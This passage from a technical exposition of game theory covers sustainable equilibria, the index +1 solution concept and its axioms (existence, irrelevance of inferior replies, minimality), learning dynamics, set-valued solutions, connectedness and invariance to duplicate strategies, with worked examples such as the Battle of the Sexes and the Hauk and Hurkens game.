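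Nash's map $f$ takes $2/3$ to $7/10$. Keeping $f$ for $x\ge 2/3$ and replacing it with the constant $7/10$ for smaller $x$ gives a continuous map that lies above the diagonal everywhere to the left of 1, so $x=1$ is its only fixed point. The same approach fails for the mixed equilibrium $x=1/2$. The graph of $f$ crosses the diagonal from below to above there, and since no value can exceed 1, it must meet the diagonal again to the right of $1/2$. Changes away from $1/2$ can move this other fixed point but cannot remove it.

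When strategy profiles have more dimensions, there is no graph to redraw, and the proof uses the Hopf Extension Theorem from algebraic topology. Suppose a region contains all the equilibria other than $\sigma$, and an arrow at each point of its boundary shows how far and in which direction the map moves that point. In two dimensions, the sum of the indices inside is the number of full turns the arrow makes going once around the boundary. If $\sigma$ has index +1, the other indices sum to 0. The theorem then guarantees that the arrows can be extended continuously over the whole region without any shrinking to zero. These arrows define a new map, which has no fixed points in the region because an arrow at a fixed point would have length zero.

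The next step is to convert the new map into payoffs. In the example, let $v(x)=\max\{x,1-x\}$ be the best payoff available against an opponent who plays L with probability $x$, and let $\delta$ be a small positive number. Suppose each player gets a bonus for playing L, which depends on the opponent's $x$:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases} v(x)-x+\delta & \text{if } x\le 2/3,\\ (9-12x)\,\delta & \text{if } 2/3\le x\le 3/4,\\ 0 & \text{if } x\ge 3/4.\end{cases}$$

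For $x\le 2/3$, L now yields $v(x)+\delta$, more than R can yield. For larger $x$, L is better even without a bonus. So L is always the better choice, and only $x=1$ survives.

This is still not a finite game, because the expected payoffs of a finite game are linear in the opponent's probabilities and $g$ is not. The construction therefore adds strategies that include a side bet, which gives the player an extra $1-8y/7$, where $y$ is the probability that the opponent plays L. The bet raises the player's payoff if $y$ is below $7/8$ and lowers it if $y$ is above. When both players choose L, the bet lowers the player's payoff by $1/7$, so all strategies that include it are inferior replies to (L, L).

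Each player gets five new pure strategies, each combining the bet with a fixed probability of L (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1). These probabilities are the points where $g$ changes slope, plus the two ends. A player whose opponent uses the new strategy with probability $y$ receives the bonus $g(y)$ for playing L. A player could still produce $x=1/2$ by mixing the strategies for 0 and 1, which would give the opponent the wrong expected bonus. A tiny payoff penalty, convex in the chosen probability, prevents this by making it optimal to mix only neighbouring strategies. Since $g$ is a straight line between neighbours, the expected bonus is then exactly $g(x)$.

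Suppose both players choose L with probability below $7/8$. Then both bet, the bonuses apply, and L is the only best reply, a contradiction. If instead one player chooses L with probability $7/8$ or more, the other's best reply is L, and then the first player's best reply is L too. Neither bets, and (L, L) is the only equilibrium.

The general proof has two further difficulties. The first is that every player needs to bet against an opponent who has moved away from $\sigma$, so at least two players must differ from $\sigma$ in any other equilibrium. This holds because $\sigma$ is isolated. If another equilibrium differed from $\sigma$ in only one player's strategy, every mixture of the two would also be an equilibrium, and $\sigma$ would lie on a line of equilibria.

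The other difficulty is that a player's bonus may depend on that player's own mixture, but payoffs can be defined only on the choices actually played. The proof has each player also copy the next player's choice, with a penalty for copying wrongly, and calculates the bonus from the copy.

The method gives no limit on how many strategies one needs, because the Hopf theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists. For two players, von Schemde and von Stengel showed that three times the number of pure strategies in the original game is always enough. But the general proof uses only that $\sigma$ is isolated, so it covers some equilibria that are not regular. In the published version, Govindan and colleagues state the theorem for all equilibria, saying that an equilibrium is isolated and has index +1 if and only if one can make it unique by adding finitely many inferior replies to it. Balthasar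 proved a parallel result for symmetric games in *Geometry and equilibria in bimatrix games* (2009). A symmetric equilibrium has index +1, in a version of the index for symmetric games, exactly when it is the only symmetric equilibrium of some larger symmetric game.

### Three axioms for the base class

The theorem makes it possible to derive the solution from axioms. The domain is the base class, the games whose equilibria are all isolated and have index +1 or −1. It includes every regular game, but not, for example, the three-player game whose two equilibria have indices −1 and +2. A solution concept on this class assigns to each game a collection of equilibria, which are its solutions. Govindan and colleagues impose three axioms, which they trace to Myerson and Hofbauer:

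- **Existence.** Every game in the base class has a solution.
- **Irrelevance of inferior replies.** If two pairs $(G,\sigma)$ and $(\bar G,\bar\sigma)$ are equivalent and both games are in the base class, then $\sigma$ is a solution of $G$ if and only if $\bar\sigma$ is a solution of $\bar G$.
- **Minimality.** Every solution that the concept selects is also selected by any other concept that satisfies existence and irrelevance.

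Only the rule that selects the equilibria with index +1 satisfies all three axioms. It satisfies existence because the indices sum to +1, and irrelevance because equivalent pairs have the same index. Take any other concept that satisfies these two axioms, and any equilibrium $\sigma$ with index +1 in a game $G$. By the theorem, $(G,\sigma)$ is equivalent to a pair $(\bar G,\sigma)$ in which $\sigma$ is the unique equilibrium. A unique equilibrium has index +1, so $\bar G$ is in the base class. Existence therefore requires the concept to select $\sigma$ in $\bar G$, and irrelevance requires it to select $\sigma$ in $G$ too.

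Every concept that satisfies existence and irrelevance must therefore select all equilibria with index +1. Minimality requires that it select no others, so it coincides with the index rule.

Each axiom is necessary for this. Without existence, the rule that never selects anything satisfies irrelevance and is smaller than every other rule, so it is the minimal rule. Without irrelevance, no rule satisfies the remaining axioms. In the Battle of the Sexes, one rule could select only (t, l) and another only (b, r). A minimal rule would have to select a subset of both, so it would select nothing, which violates existence.

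Without minimality, Nash equilibrium qualifies, since every game has an equilibrium and a profile remains an equilibrium when inferior replies are added or deleted. So do many rules that select all equilibria with index +1 and only some of the others. One such rule adds only the index −1 equilibria in which every player's payoff is positive. It satisfies irrelevance because equivalent pairs have the same equilibrium payoffs, and it keeps the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes.

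So existence and irrelevance determine what a solution concept must include, and minimality alone excludes the rest. Minimality is unusual because it refers to other solution concepts rather than to anything players do. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the mixed equilibrium can reject minimality and keep the other two axioms. Excluding that equilibrium therefore needs a separate argument, such as Myerson's about norms.

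Irrelevance is a strong requirement too. Consider a game in which two players get 100 each for matching on one strategy, 1 each for matching on the other, and 0 otherwise. Both pure equilibria are strict, so deleting the inferior replies to either one leaves a game with a single profile. Any concept that satisfies existence and irrelevance must therefore select both, even the one with payoffs of 1. Any comparison between two strict equilibria uses payoffs that are immaterial to each under irrelevance, so John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 procedure, which selects a single equilibrium in every game, must violate the axiom. In Myerson's terms this is not a defect of irrelevance, because he was asking which norms can last, and a society can be stuck with a bad one.

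### Why unused best replies have to stay

Irrelevance allows one to delete only inferior replies. Govindan and colleagues show by examples that a broader axiom, which allows one to delete any unused strategy, does not work, even though every unused strategy in a regular equilibrium is an inferior reply.

For example, the game with payoffs (1,1) at (t, l) and (0,0) everywhere else has a doubtful equilibrium, (b, r), that uses weakly dominated strategies. If a definition allowed deleting unused best replies, (b, r) would be sustainable, because deleting t and l leaves it as the only profile. Hofbauer's definition allows deleting only inferior replies, and (b, r) has none. Adding strategies cannot make (b, r) the unique equilibrium either, because its index is 0.

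Equilibria with nonzero index can also cause trouble. In the three-player game whose only equilibrium changes index from +1 to −1, players 1 and 2 can each play a coordination game, which pays them 6 each if they match, or choose an alternative strategy. In equilibrium, both mix equally between the two coordination strategies and expect 3. The alternatives also pay 3, so they are unused best replies. Deleting them and player 3's unused strategies leaves a two-by-two coordination game, whose mixed equilibrium has index −1.

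Under the broader axiom, a solution concept would have to select the equilibrium in the large game, by existence, and therefore in the small game, by irrelevance. It would then have to keep the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, even with minimality imposed. Coordination games motivated the concept, so the broader axiom would defeat the concept's purpose.

Pure equilibria can have this problem too. Another of their three-player games has a single equilibrium in pure strategies, and deleting two unused best replies turns it into one point on an interval of equilibria.

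Both of these examples need a third player. Henk Norde proved in 1999 that the unique equilibrium of a two-player game has no unused best replies, so there are none to delete. The definition also depends on keeping the number of players fixed. If we treat the small coordination game as a game between players 1 and 2 only, adding a third player and some strategies makes an equilibrium with index −1 unique. Govindan and colleagues credit Hofbauer with raising this issue and leave open how generally such additions can make such an equilibrium unique.

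### Dynamic arguments for index +1

Myerson's story about norms suggests testing, without axioms, whether play returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance when people gradually shift towards strategies with higher payoffs. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it.

Equilibria with index −1 fail this test under a very large class of adjustment processes. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (Du, 2026) gives a short version of the argument for symmetric two-player games with $n$ strategies. Let $y$ be the displacement from a mixed equilibrium that uses all strategies, written with $n-1$ coordinates because the probabilities sum to 1. The payoff advantage of moving in each direction is $By$, where $B$ is a matrix of payoff differences, and the index is $(-1)^{n-1}$ times the sign of $\det B$. Near the equilibrium,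 the adjustment process is approximately $\dot y = Dy$ for some matrix $D$.

If the equilibrium is stable, the eigenvalues of $D$ have negative real parts, so $\det D$ has the sign $(-1)^{n-1}$. If people never move in a direction that lowers their payoff, then $(Dy)^{\top}By\ge 0$ for every $y$, which implies that $\det D\cdot\det B\ge 0$. So $\det B$ also has the sign $(-1)^{n-1}$, and the index is +1. For a two-strategy coordination game that pays 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, $n=2$ and $B$ is the single number 2. The mixed equilibrium has index −1, and since $B$ is positive, any movement that raises payoffs leads away from it.

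Stefano Demichelis and Klaus Ritzberger proved the general result in 2003. Demichelis and Germano showed that the index does not depend on the dynamics either, so we can conclude, without knowing which process people follow, that an equilibrium with index −1 is unstable.

McLennan built this into what he calls the index +1 principle, which combines the mathematical result with the hypothesis that an outcome will not keep recurring unless it is stable under some natural process of adjustment. He reports that no experiment had tested the principle directly by 2016, but he finds substantial support for it in many experiments on games and markets with several equilibria. He also concedes that players who fully understood a gradual process of adjustment would exploit it instead of following it, so every argument based on such a process relies on some assumption about behaviour that goes beyond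 rationality.

Some algorithms also select equilibria with index +1. The Lemke–Howson method does so when it starts from its artificial point, and Herings and Peeters found that other path-following methods do the same. However, Balthasar found a generic class of two-player games with a positive-index equilibrium that one such method, the van den Elzen–Talman algorithm, cannot trace.

### An unstable equilibrium with index +1

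The dynamic argument shows that an equilibrium must have index +1 to be stable, but Hofbauer noticed that this is not sufficient. His example is the three-by-three coordination game that pays 10 for a match, in which the equal mixture has index +1 and is therefore sustainable. This is a potential game whose potential is the players' common payoff, so that payoff rises whenever a player switches to a strategy that pays more. Every natural adjustment process increases the common payoff. At the equal mixture it is 10/3, and small coordinated shifts towards any one strategy raise it. Under every such process, play therefore moves away from this equilibrium and towards one of the three pure ones.

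It is instructive to see how the equal mixture can nevertheless become unique. Call player 1's strategies t, m and b and player 2's l, m and r, so that the players match at (t, l), (m, m) and (b, r). Von Schemde keeps all of these and gives player 2 three more columns, x, y and z:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | (0,11) | (10,5) | (0,−10) |
| **m** | (0,−10) | (0,11) | (10,5) |
| **b** | (10,5) | (0,−10) | (0,11) |

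Each new column gives player 2 an average of 2 against the equal mixture of rows, compared with 10/3 from l, m or r, so the new columns are inferior replies. The pure equilibria disappear, because at each one a new column gives player 2 a payoff of 11 instead of 10. If player 1 plays t, player 2 switches to x; player 1 then switches to b, player 2 to z, player 1 to m, player 2 to y, and player 1 back to t. The half-half mixtures disappear too, because against each one a new column gives player 2 a payoff of 8, while the old ones give 5.

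The larger game has only one equilibrium, but it is no more stable than before. Near the equal mixture, the new columns give lower payoffs than the old ones, so people who adjust towards better replies don't use them and drift away from the mixture as before. Once they are far enough away, their best replies cycle. So if a norm is something a society can reach and keep, a unique equilibrium need not be one. This casts doubt on Hofbauer's second premise, that a unique equilibrium is always sustainable.

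Du offers a partial reply. Hofbauer calls an equilibrium learnable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one myopic adjustment dynamic, a sufficiently smooth process that never moves in a direction that lowers payoffs and stays put at equilibria. Hofbauer stated in 2003 that an equilibrium of a generic two-player game is learnable if and only if its index is +1, but according to Du no full proof has appeared. Du proves the missing half, that index +1 implies learnability, for symmetric games. The three-by-three coordination game is an exception because the off-diagonal entries of its matrix $B$ are exactly equal, and Du suggests that some small changes of payoff would make the equal mixture learnable.

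The dynamics that achieve this are rather odd, though. Du constructs them as $\dot y=(\alpha I+\beta J)By$, where $\alpha>0$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a rotation by 90 degrees. The $\alpha$ term moves play towards higher payoffs, and the $\beta$ term moves it sideways, with no gain or loss. If $B$ has diagonal entries $a$ and $d$ and off-diagonal entries $b$ and $c$, stability requires $\alpha(a+d)+\beta(b-c)<0$. In Du's version of the coordination game, which pays 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, $a+d=4$ and $b=c=1$, so the condition fails for every $\beta$. If a small change of payoffs makes $b$ and $c$ differ by 0.01, $\beta$ has to be about 400 times as large as $\alpha$, so people would have to move almost entirely sideways. This satisfies the definition of a myopic adjustment dynamic, but it describes poorly how norms form, so the objection still largely holds.

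A stricter view of learning would exclude many more equilibria. A learning process is uncoupled if each player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoffs. For standard uncoupled processes, *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) cites results that play converges stably to an equilibrium if and only if that equilibrium is strict. Requiring such convergence would reject the equal mixture in the three-by-three game, but it would also reject the only equilibrium of matching pennies and so violate existence. Some mixed equilibria survive the weaker requirement that play which starts nearby stays nearby. The paper connects this weaker stability with weak Pareto optimality, the condition that no other profile gives every player more. The equal mixture in the coordination game fails this condition, since everyone would be better off at any pure equilibrium.

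More elaborate learning rules, by contrast, can make isolated equilibria learnable. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows this for rules with additional internal variables that evolve over time. But no single rule works for every game, and some mixed equilibria are learnable only if the internal part of the rule is unstable. The claim "unstable under all natural dynamics" therefore applies only to a particular class of processes, and its strength depends on how well that class describes people.

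A defender of the concept can also accept the objection and refine further. In the coordination game, the three pure equilibria have index +1 and are asymptotically stable under every natural process, so the concept errs there by keeping one equilibrium too many. Hofbauer conjectured that every regular game has at least one equilibrium with index +1 that is asymptotically stable under some natural process, and the question was still open when Govindan and colleagues wrote in 2021. If he is right, one could keep only the stable equilibria and every regular game would still have at least one.

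One could also require an equilibrium with index +1 to be persistent or settled. A settled equilibrium uses only strategies from a smallest block of conventional strategies that nobody wants to leave while the others mostly keep to it. In the coordination game each pure equilibrium is such a block, so the equal mixture is neither settled nor persistent. Either requirement would violate the axioms, because existence and irrelevance together force a concept to select every equilibrium with index +1. The published version of Govindan and colleagues' paper proposes another restriction, strongly sustainable equilibria, to address a separate problem with games that people play side by side.

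## Existence and connectedness: why a solution must be a set of equilibria

The rule that keeps the equilibria with index +1 works only in the base class. To extend it, Govindan and colleagues first widen the existence axiom to require that every finite game have at least one solution. Although Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, a rule that selects only sustainable equilibria violates this axiom, even in the one-row game.

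Existence is worth keeping if there is a reasonable way to satisfy it, although some otherwise attractive solution concepts fail it. In *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, Hauk and Hurkens (1999) studied Jeroen Swinkels's equilibrium evolutionarily stable sets, which are minimal closed sets of equilibria that a population does not leave when a small group of newcomers enters, provided the newcomers' strategies are best replies after entry. They found that these sets capture a kind of reasoning that more demanding concepts miss, but acknowledged that some generic games have none. Giving up existence would be worse still for sustainability, because ties are built into the normal forms of game trees.

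### An equilibrium in a continuum cannot become unique

In the one-row game, player 2 gets 2 from either column, and player 1 gets 3 if player 2 plays L and 2 if player 2 plays R. Every probability $q$ of L gives an equilibrium. Suppose we try to make $q=1$ the only equilibrium by adding strategies that are inferior replies to it. A new column must give player 2 less than 2 against T, so player 2 never uses it while player 1 plays T, and it eliminates no equilibria. A new row must give player 1 less than 3 against L, but it can give any amount against R. Let it give 0 against L and 10 against R. Player 1 then prefers it to T whenever $10(1-q)>2+q$, or $q<8/11$. This eliminates the equilibria with $q<8/11$, but all those with $q\ge 8/11$ remain.

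A better row leaves less. If it pays $3-\varepsilon$ against L and a large amount $b$ against R, T remains a best reply when

$$\varepsilon q\ge (b-2)(1-q).$$

At $q=1$ the left side is positive and the right side is zero, so the inequality also holds for $q$ slightly below 1. We can make the remaining interval as short as we like, but we can't reduce it to a point.

Govindan and colleagues prove the same for every equilibrium that is not isolated. Let $\sigma$ be such an equilibrium of $G$, and suppose that adding and deleting inferior replies to $\sigma$ produces a game $\hat G$ in which $\sigma$ is the only equilibrium. Since $\sigma$ is not isolated, some sequence of other equilibria $\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\dots$ of $G$ converges to it. There are only finitely many pure strategies, so we can choose a sequence whose members all use the same ones.

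1. Each pure strategy that the $\sigma^k$ use is a best reply to every $\sigma^k$, and by continuity also to $\sigma$. None of them is an inferior reply to $\sigma$, so they all still exist in $\hat G$, and players can still play each $\sigma^k$ there.
2. No $\sigma^k$ is an equilibrium of $\hat G$, so at each one some player gains by switching to another pure strategy. We can again pick out a subsequence for which this is always the same player $i$ and the same strategy $\tau$.
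3. In the limit, $\tau$ does at least as well against $\sigma$ as player $i$'s own strategy does. It is therefore a best reply to $\sigma$ in $\hat G$, which means that it is not one of the added strategies. Player $i$ already had it in $G$.
4. Switching to $\tau$ is then profitable at $\sigma^k$ in $G$ as well, but $\sigma^k$ is an equilibrium of $G$, a contradiction.

So no equilibrium of the one-row game is sustainable, and the same holds in any game whose equilibria all lie in continuous families.

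### An independent argument from dominated strategies

Kohlberg and Mertens had already concluded in 1986 that solutions should be sets, without using sustainability or the index. The table gives their example, which Hillas and Kohlberg reproduce, with player 1's payoffs on the left and player 2's on the right:

| | Player 1: L | R | Player 2: L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
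| **M** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

T strictly dominates both M and B, so player 1 plays T in every equilibrium, and player 2 is then indifferent between L and R. The equilibria are the same as in the one-row game.

Suppose that a solution must be a single admissible equilibrium and must not change when a dominated strategy is deleted. Against T, both columns give player 2 the same payoff. If B is deleted, she gets 1 from L and 0 from R against M, so L weakly dominates R and only (T, L) is admissible. If M is deleted instead, she gets 1 from R and 0 from L against B, so R weakly dominates L and only (T, R) is admissible. The solution of the full game would have to equal both, which is impossible.

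If solutions are sets, we can impose the weaker requirement that a solution contain a solution of the game that remains after the deletion. It must then contain both (T, L) and (T, R). If it must also be connected, it is the whole interval, because a connected subset of an interval that contains both endpoints contains every point between them.

The argument depends on admissibility and iterated dominance, so someone who rejects either condition can still select single equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg acknowledge the option of settling for Nash equilibrium or for perfect equilibrium in the normal form. They prefer to give up single equilibria, though they call their understanding of the issue "very incomplete and sketchy".

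Their reason comes from interpreting a mixed strategy as other people's uncertainty about what a player will do. In their example, player 1 first chooses T, which ends the game with 3 for each player, or B. After B, player 2 chooses L, which ends the game with 4 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, or R. After R, player 1 chooses U, with 0 for each, or D, with 2 for each. By backward induction, player 1 would choose D, so player 2 would choose R. Player 1 therefore expects 2 from B and chooses T to get 3. This reasoning leads to a single equilibrium, in which player 2 plans to play R for certain.

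But player 2 moves only if player 1 has done what the reasoning says he will not do. At that point she has little reason to be confident that he would go on to choose D, so she could reasonably choose either L or R. To choose T, player 1 doesn't need to know which she would choose, only that L is no more likely than R. If he expects L with probability $q$, the most he can get from B is $4q+2(1-q)=2+2q$, so T is optimal as long as $q$ is at most 1/2. Hillas and Kohlberg therefore accept as the solution every profile in which player 1 plays T and $q\le 1/2$. These profiles form the game's only stable set.

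This reading is a little less convincing in the one-row game. Nobody's decision depends on $q$, but player 1's payoff does, so he might well want to know $q$.

### Connectedness

Once solutions can be sets, existence is too easy to satisfy. Outside the base class, a rule could return the set of all equilibria as each game's only solution. This set always exists and excludes no equilibrium. Solutions could also combine unrelated equilibria, such as the two pure equilibria of the Battle of the Sexes. These are competing norms, and if each player follows a different one, both get 0.

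The connectedness axiom prevents this by requiring every solution to be a connected set of Nash equilibria, which therefore lies within a single component. Govindan and Wilson argue that a theory needs connectedness to select among outcomes and payoffs at all. The axiom works best in game trees with perfect recall and generic payoffs, where all the equilibria in a component have the same outcome, so those in a connected solution do too. In the entry game, for example, a solution may contain many equilibria in which player 1 stays out, but it can't also contain the one in which he enters. These equilibria differ only in what players would do at points that play doesn't reach. This fits Hillas and Kohlberg's idea that each solution should describe one pattern of behaviour, and they conclude that some form of connectedness "seems to be required".

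The defence is weaker when the tree's own payoffs contain ties. The interval in the one-row game is connected, but player 1's payoff varies between 2 and 3 along it. Connectedness also doesn't guarantee that strategies taken from different equilibria in a component form an equilibrium together. The two-player minimal diversity game gives a positive payoff only when the players choose different strategies. With three or more strategies, the profiles (1, 2) and (2, 1) belong to the same component, because a path of equilibria connects them. Player 1 can shift gradually from 1 to 3, then player 2 from 2 to 1, then player 1 from 3 to 2. But if player 1 follows (1, 2) and player 2 follows (2, 1), both choose strategy 1 and get nothing. So the objection to combining the two norms in the Battle of the Sexes also applies inside some components.

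Connectedness can also enlarge a solution. Kohlberg and Mertens defined a stable set as a minimal set of equilibria such that, whenever players are forced to make small mistakes, the resulting game has an equilibrium near the set. Such a set need not be connected. In a game by van Damme that Hauk and Hurkens discuss, player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 2, or enter a game in which player 2 has three strategies. One of these stable sets consists of two equilibria. Player 1 stays out in both, while player 2 plans to play her first two strategies with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 in one and 1/3 and 2/3 in the other. Mertens's later definition, which requires connectedness, adds all the equilibria between them. Player 1 stays out in those too, so the predicted outcome doesn't change.

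Govindan and Wilson require solutions to be closed as well as connected, which means that a solution contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. In the one-row game, this excludes the set of all $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, but not the set that also includes 0 and 1. They regard closedness as a mild technical condition and don't need it for their results about outcomes. If all members of a set have the same outcome, adding their limits cannot introduce a new one, because outcomes vary continuously with strategies. Whole components are always closed, so the condition doesn't affect a rule that selects components.

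### Why sustainability does not extend directly to sets

Hofbauer's definition can be extended to sets by calling a connected set of equilibria sustainable if some game has exactly this set as its equilibria and differs from the original game only in strategies that are inferior replies to every equilibrium in the set. The interval in the one-row game is sustainable because it already contains all the game's equilibria.

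Govindan and colleagues show that only whole components can satisfy this definition. Suppose a set $U$ satisfies it but is only part of a component. The equilibria of a finite game form a closed set, so $U$ is closed. Because the component is connected, some $\sigma$ in $U$ is the limit of equilibria outside $U$. The four-step proof applies to $\sigma$. The strategies that these equilibria use are best replies to $\sigma$, so they cannot be deleted. Any strategy that makes a deviation profitable arbitrarily close to $\sigma$ is also a best reply to $\sigma$, so it cannot be added.

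A sustainable component must also have index +1, for the same reason as a sustainable equilibrium. This is where the definition breaks down, because some games have no component of index +1. The minimal diversity game with two players and four strategies is one of them, since its two components have indices −1 and +2. Hauk and Hurkens give another, in which player 1 can stay out or enter a three-by-three game:

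| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | (6,6) | (2,2) | (0,7) |
| **M** | (2,2) | (6,6) | (0,0) |
| **B** | (0,0) | (7,0) | (1,1) |
| **Out** | (3,0) | (3,0) | (3,0) |

The three-by-three game has three equilibria. The half-half mixture of T and M against the half-half mixture of L and C gives player 1 a payoff of 4, the equal mixture of all three strategies gives him 8/3, and (B, R) gives him 1. Since staying out gives him 3, he enters only if he expects the first. The full game therefore has two components of equilibria, one consisting of this half-half equilibrium and the other of the equilibria in which he stays out.

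At the half-half equilibrium, B gives player 1 a payoff of 3.5 and Out gives him 3, while R gives player 2 a payoff of 3.5. These are all below the equilibrium payoff of 4, so we can delete the three strategies without changing the equilibrium's index. A two-by-two coordination game remains, and its mixed equilibrium has index −1. The component in which player 1 stays out must therefore have index +2.

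We can check this by giving player 2 a small bonus $\varepsilon$ for playing R when player 1 stays out. Two equilibria remain near the component. One is (Out, R), which is strict and has index +1. In the other, player 1 plays T and M with probability $\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$ each and otherwise stays out, and player 2 plays L, C and R with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. If we add 1 to every payoff, the determinants in Shapley's formula are 128 and $4+40\varepsilon$. Both are positive and each player uses three strategies, so this equilibrium also has index +1.

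Govindan and colleagues also cite a two-player example that Klaus Ritzberger published in 2002, and they adapt the Hauk and Hurkens game to three players. The third player and some extra strategies eliminate every equilibrium in the component of index +2 except one, which is in pure strategies and inherits that index. The only other equilibrium is the half-half mixture, with index −1. Neither equilibrium is sustainable, and since both are isolated, allowing solutions to be sets makes no difference in this game.

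Since no definition along these lines guarantees existence, Govindan and colleagues turn to axioms. They keep the index rule on the base class and ask which rules for all finite games agree with it there and satisfy existence, connectedness and further conditions. One of these is a version of irrelevance for sets, which requires that a solution remain a solution when one adds or deletes strategies that are inferior replies to every equilibrium in it. They don't need an equivalent of minimality, because minimality has already been applied in the base class.

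These conditions partly settle the Hauk and Hurkens game. If the half-half equilibrium were a solution, irrelevance would make it a solution of the two-by-two coordination game that remains after deleting B, Out and R. That game is in the base class, where the index rule rejects the mixed equilibrium. The original game must have a solution, and connectedness confines it to one component, so it lies in the component where player 1 stays out. Some will dislike this result, since both players get 4 in the rejected equilibrium, whereas player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 0 if player 1 stays out. An argument by van Damme also favours the rejected equilibrium, because a player who gives up a certain 3 must be expecting 4. Hauk and Hurkens built the example to show that hyperstability does not always agree with this argument, because staying out is also a hyperstable outcome.

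The same shortcut doesn't work in the minimal diversity game with four strategies. Its equilibrium with index −1 is the equal mixture, which uses every strategy, so there are no inferior replies to delete and the game doesn't reduce to one in the base class.

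## Invariance to duplicate strategies and equivalent games

Irrelevance covers only strategies that are inferior replies to a solution. It does not apply to a duplicate of a strategy already in use, because the duplicate is also a best reply. The invariance axiom of Govindan and colleagues requires equivalent games, which differ only in redundant strategies, to have equivalent solutions.

### Duplicates and the reduced normal form

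Govindan and Wilson (2004), in *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria*, call two strategies of a player equivalent if they give every player the same expected payoff, whatever the others do. A pure strategy is a duplicate if it is equivalent to another of that player's strategies, pure or mixed. A new row that gives player 1 the same payoffs as an old row but gives player 2 different ones is therefore not a duplicate of the old row.

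Deleting duplicates one at a time until none remain gives the reduced normal form. The order of deletion does not matter. Two columns that give the same payoffs against all the remaining rows also do so against a deleted row, because that row was equivalent to a mixture of the remaining ones. Deleting rows therefore cannot create new duplicates among the columns. In the entry game, the rows (Out, L) and (Out, R) are duplicates, so the reduced normal form has three rows instead of four.

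The Battle of the Sexes shows what happens when a mixture becomes a pure strategy. Suppose that player 1 gets a third row c, which means "toss a fair coin and play t on heads and b on tails":

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | (3,2) | (0,0) |
| **b** | (0,0) | (2,3) |
| **c** | (3/2, 1) | (1, 3/2) |

If player 1 plays t, b and c with probabilities $x_t$, $x_b$ and $x_c$, he is in effect playing the original game with probabilities

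$$f(x_t,x_b,x_c)=\Big(x_t+\tfrac12 x_c,\;\; x_b+\tfrac12 x_c\Big).$$

This formula translates every equilibrium of the larger game into one of the smaller game. Only $x_t=1$ translates into playing t for certain, so (t, l) corresponds to (t, l) alone, and likewise for (b, r). In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays t with probability 3/5. He can now do this by using c with any probability from 0 to 4/5 and adjusting the probabilities of t and b. At the upper end of this range, he plays c with probability 4/5 and t with probability 1/5. Against player 2's mixture, each of the three rows gives him an expected payoff of 6/5.

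The equilibria of the large game therefore form two points and an interval, while those of the small game are three points. Under the axiom, a concept that excludes the mixed equilibrium in the small game must exclude every solution in the large game that translates into it, and a concept that includes the mixed equilibrium must include at least one such solution. Govindan and Wilson use a weaker condition in their 2004 paper, under which a solution of the small game only has to contain the translation of some solution of the large game.

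### The case for the axiom

Adding c doesn't change what player 1 can bring about, because he could always toss a coin privately. Hillas and Kohlberg find it hard to see how anyone could stop him. Player 2 can't tell whether he tossed a coin or followed the instruction "play c", and she has no reason to care. If we think of player 1's mixed strategy as player 2's uncertainty about his choice, she can hold the same opinions about t and b in both games.

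Hillas and Kohlberg put the argument in terms of a single player's decision. If the same choices are rational for a player in two games, given his beliefs about what the others will do, then he would follow the same recommendations in both. If this holds for every player and all beliefs, the same combinations of choices and beliefs are self-enforcing in both games. Govindan and Wilson add in their 2025 paper that Nash equilibrium has this property and that a refinement should inherit it.

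The argument proves more than invariance to duplicates, because many changes of payoff also leave every rational choice the same. Hillas and Kohlberg give this example, with the original game on the left and the changed one on the right:

| | Original: L | R | Changed: L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | (9,9) | (0,7) | (2,2) | (0,0) |
| **B** | (7,0) | (8,8) | (0,0) | (8,8) |

The changed game subtracts 7 from player 1's payoff whenever player 2 plays L, and 7 from player 2's payoff whenever player 1 plays T. Neither player can affect his own loss, so their best replies stay the same. In both games, T is a best reply for player 1 exactly when L has probability at least 4/5. But both players prefer (T, L) in the original game and (B, R) in the changed one, so a rule that picks the equilibrium both prefer would reverse its choice.

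Jean-François Mertens used the term "ordinality" for the requirement that such changes make no difference. Mertens (2004), in *Ordinality in non cooperative games*, starts from a definition so abstract that he describes it as "apparently unmanageable" and derives a simple test from it. As Hillas and Kohlberg explain the test, a solution may depend only on the reduced normal form and on the best replies to completely mixed profiles, in which every pure strategy has positive probability. Considering only these profiles builds in admissibility, because a weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply to any of them.

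The positive-index solution satisfies a version of ordinality that compares best replies to all profiles, since the best-reply map determines the index. It fails Mertens's stricter version, which compares best replies only to completely mixed profiles. For example, we can add a row M to the one-row game that pays (1,1) against L and (0,0) against R. Player 2 is still indifferent if player 1 plays T for certain, so the interval of equilibria remains and has index +1. If we then reduce her payoff at (T, R) from 2 to 1, no best reply to a completely mixed profile changes, because she already strictly preferred L against completely mixed strategies. The two games are therefore equivalent under Mertens's version. But (T, L) is the only equilibrium of the second game, so the positive-index solution changes from an interval to a point.

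### Trees with the same reduced normal form

Many different trees can have the same reduced normal form. Govindan and Wilson cite a theorem that Thompson proved in 1952 for trees without chance moves. If two such trees have the same reduced normal form, one can turn either into the other with four elementary transformations:

- exchanging the order of two moves when the player who moves later does not observe the earlier move;
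- merging two successive choices by the same player into one, or splitting one choice into two;
- adding or removing a move that affects no payoffs and that nobody observes;
- changing what a player is told about the past, if his own earlier choices already settle it.

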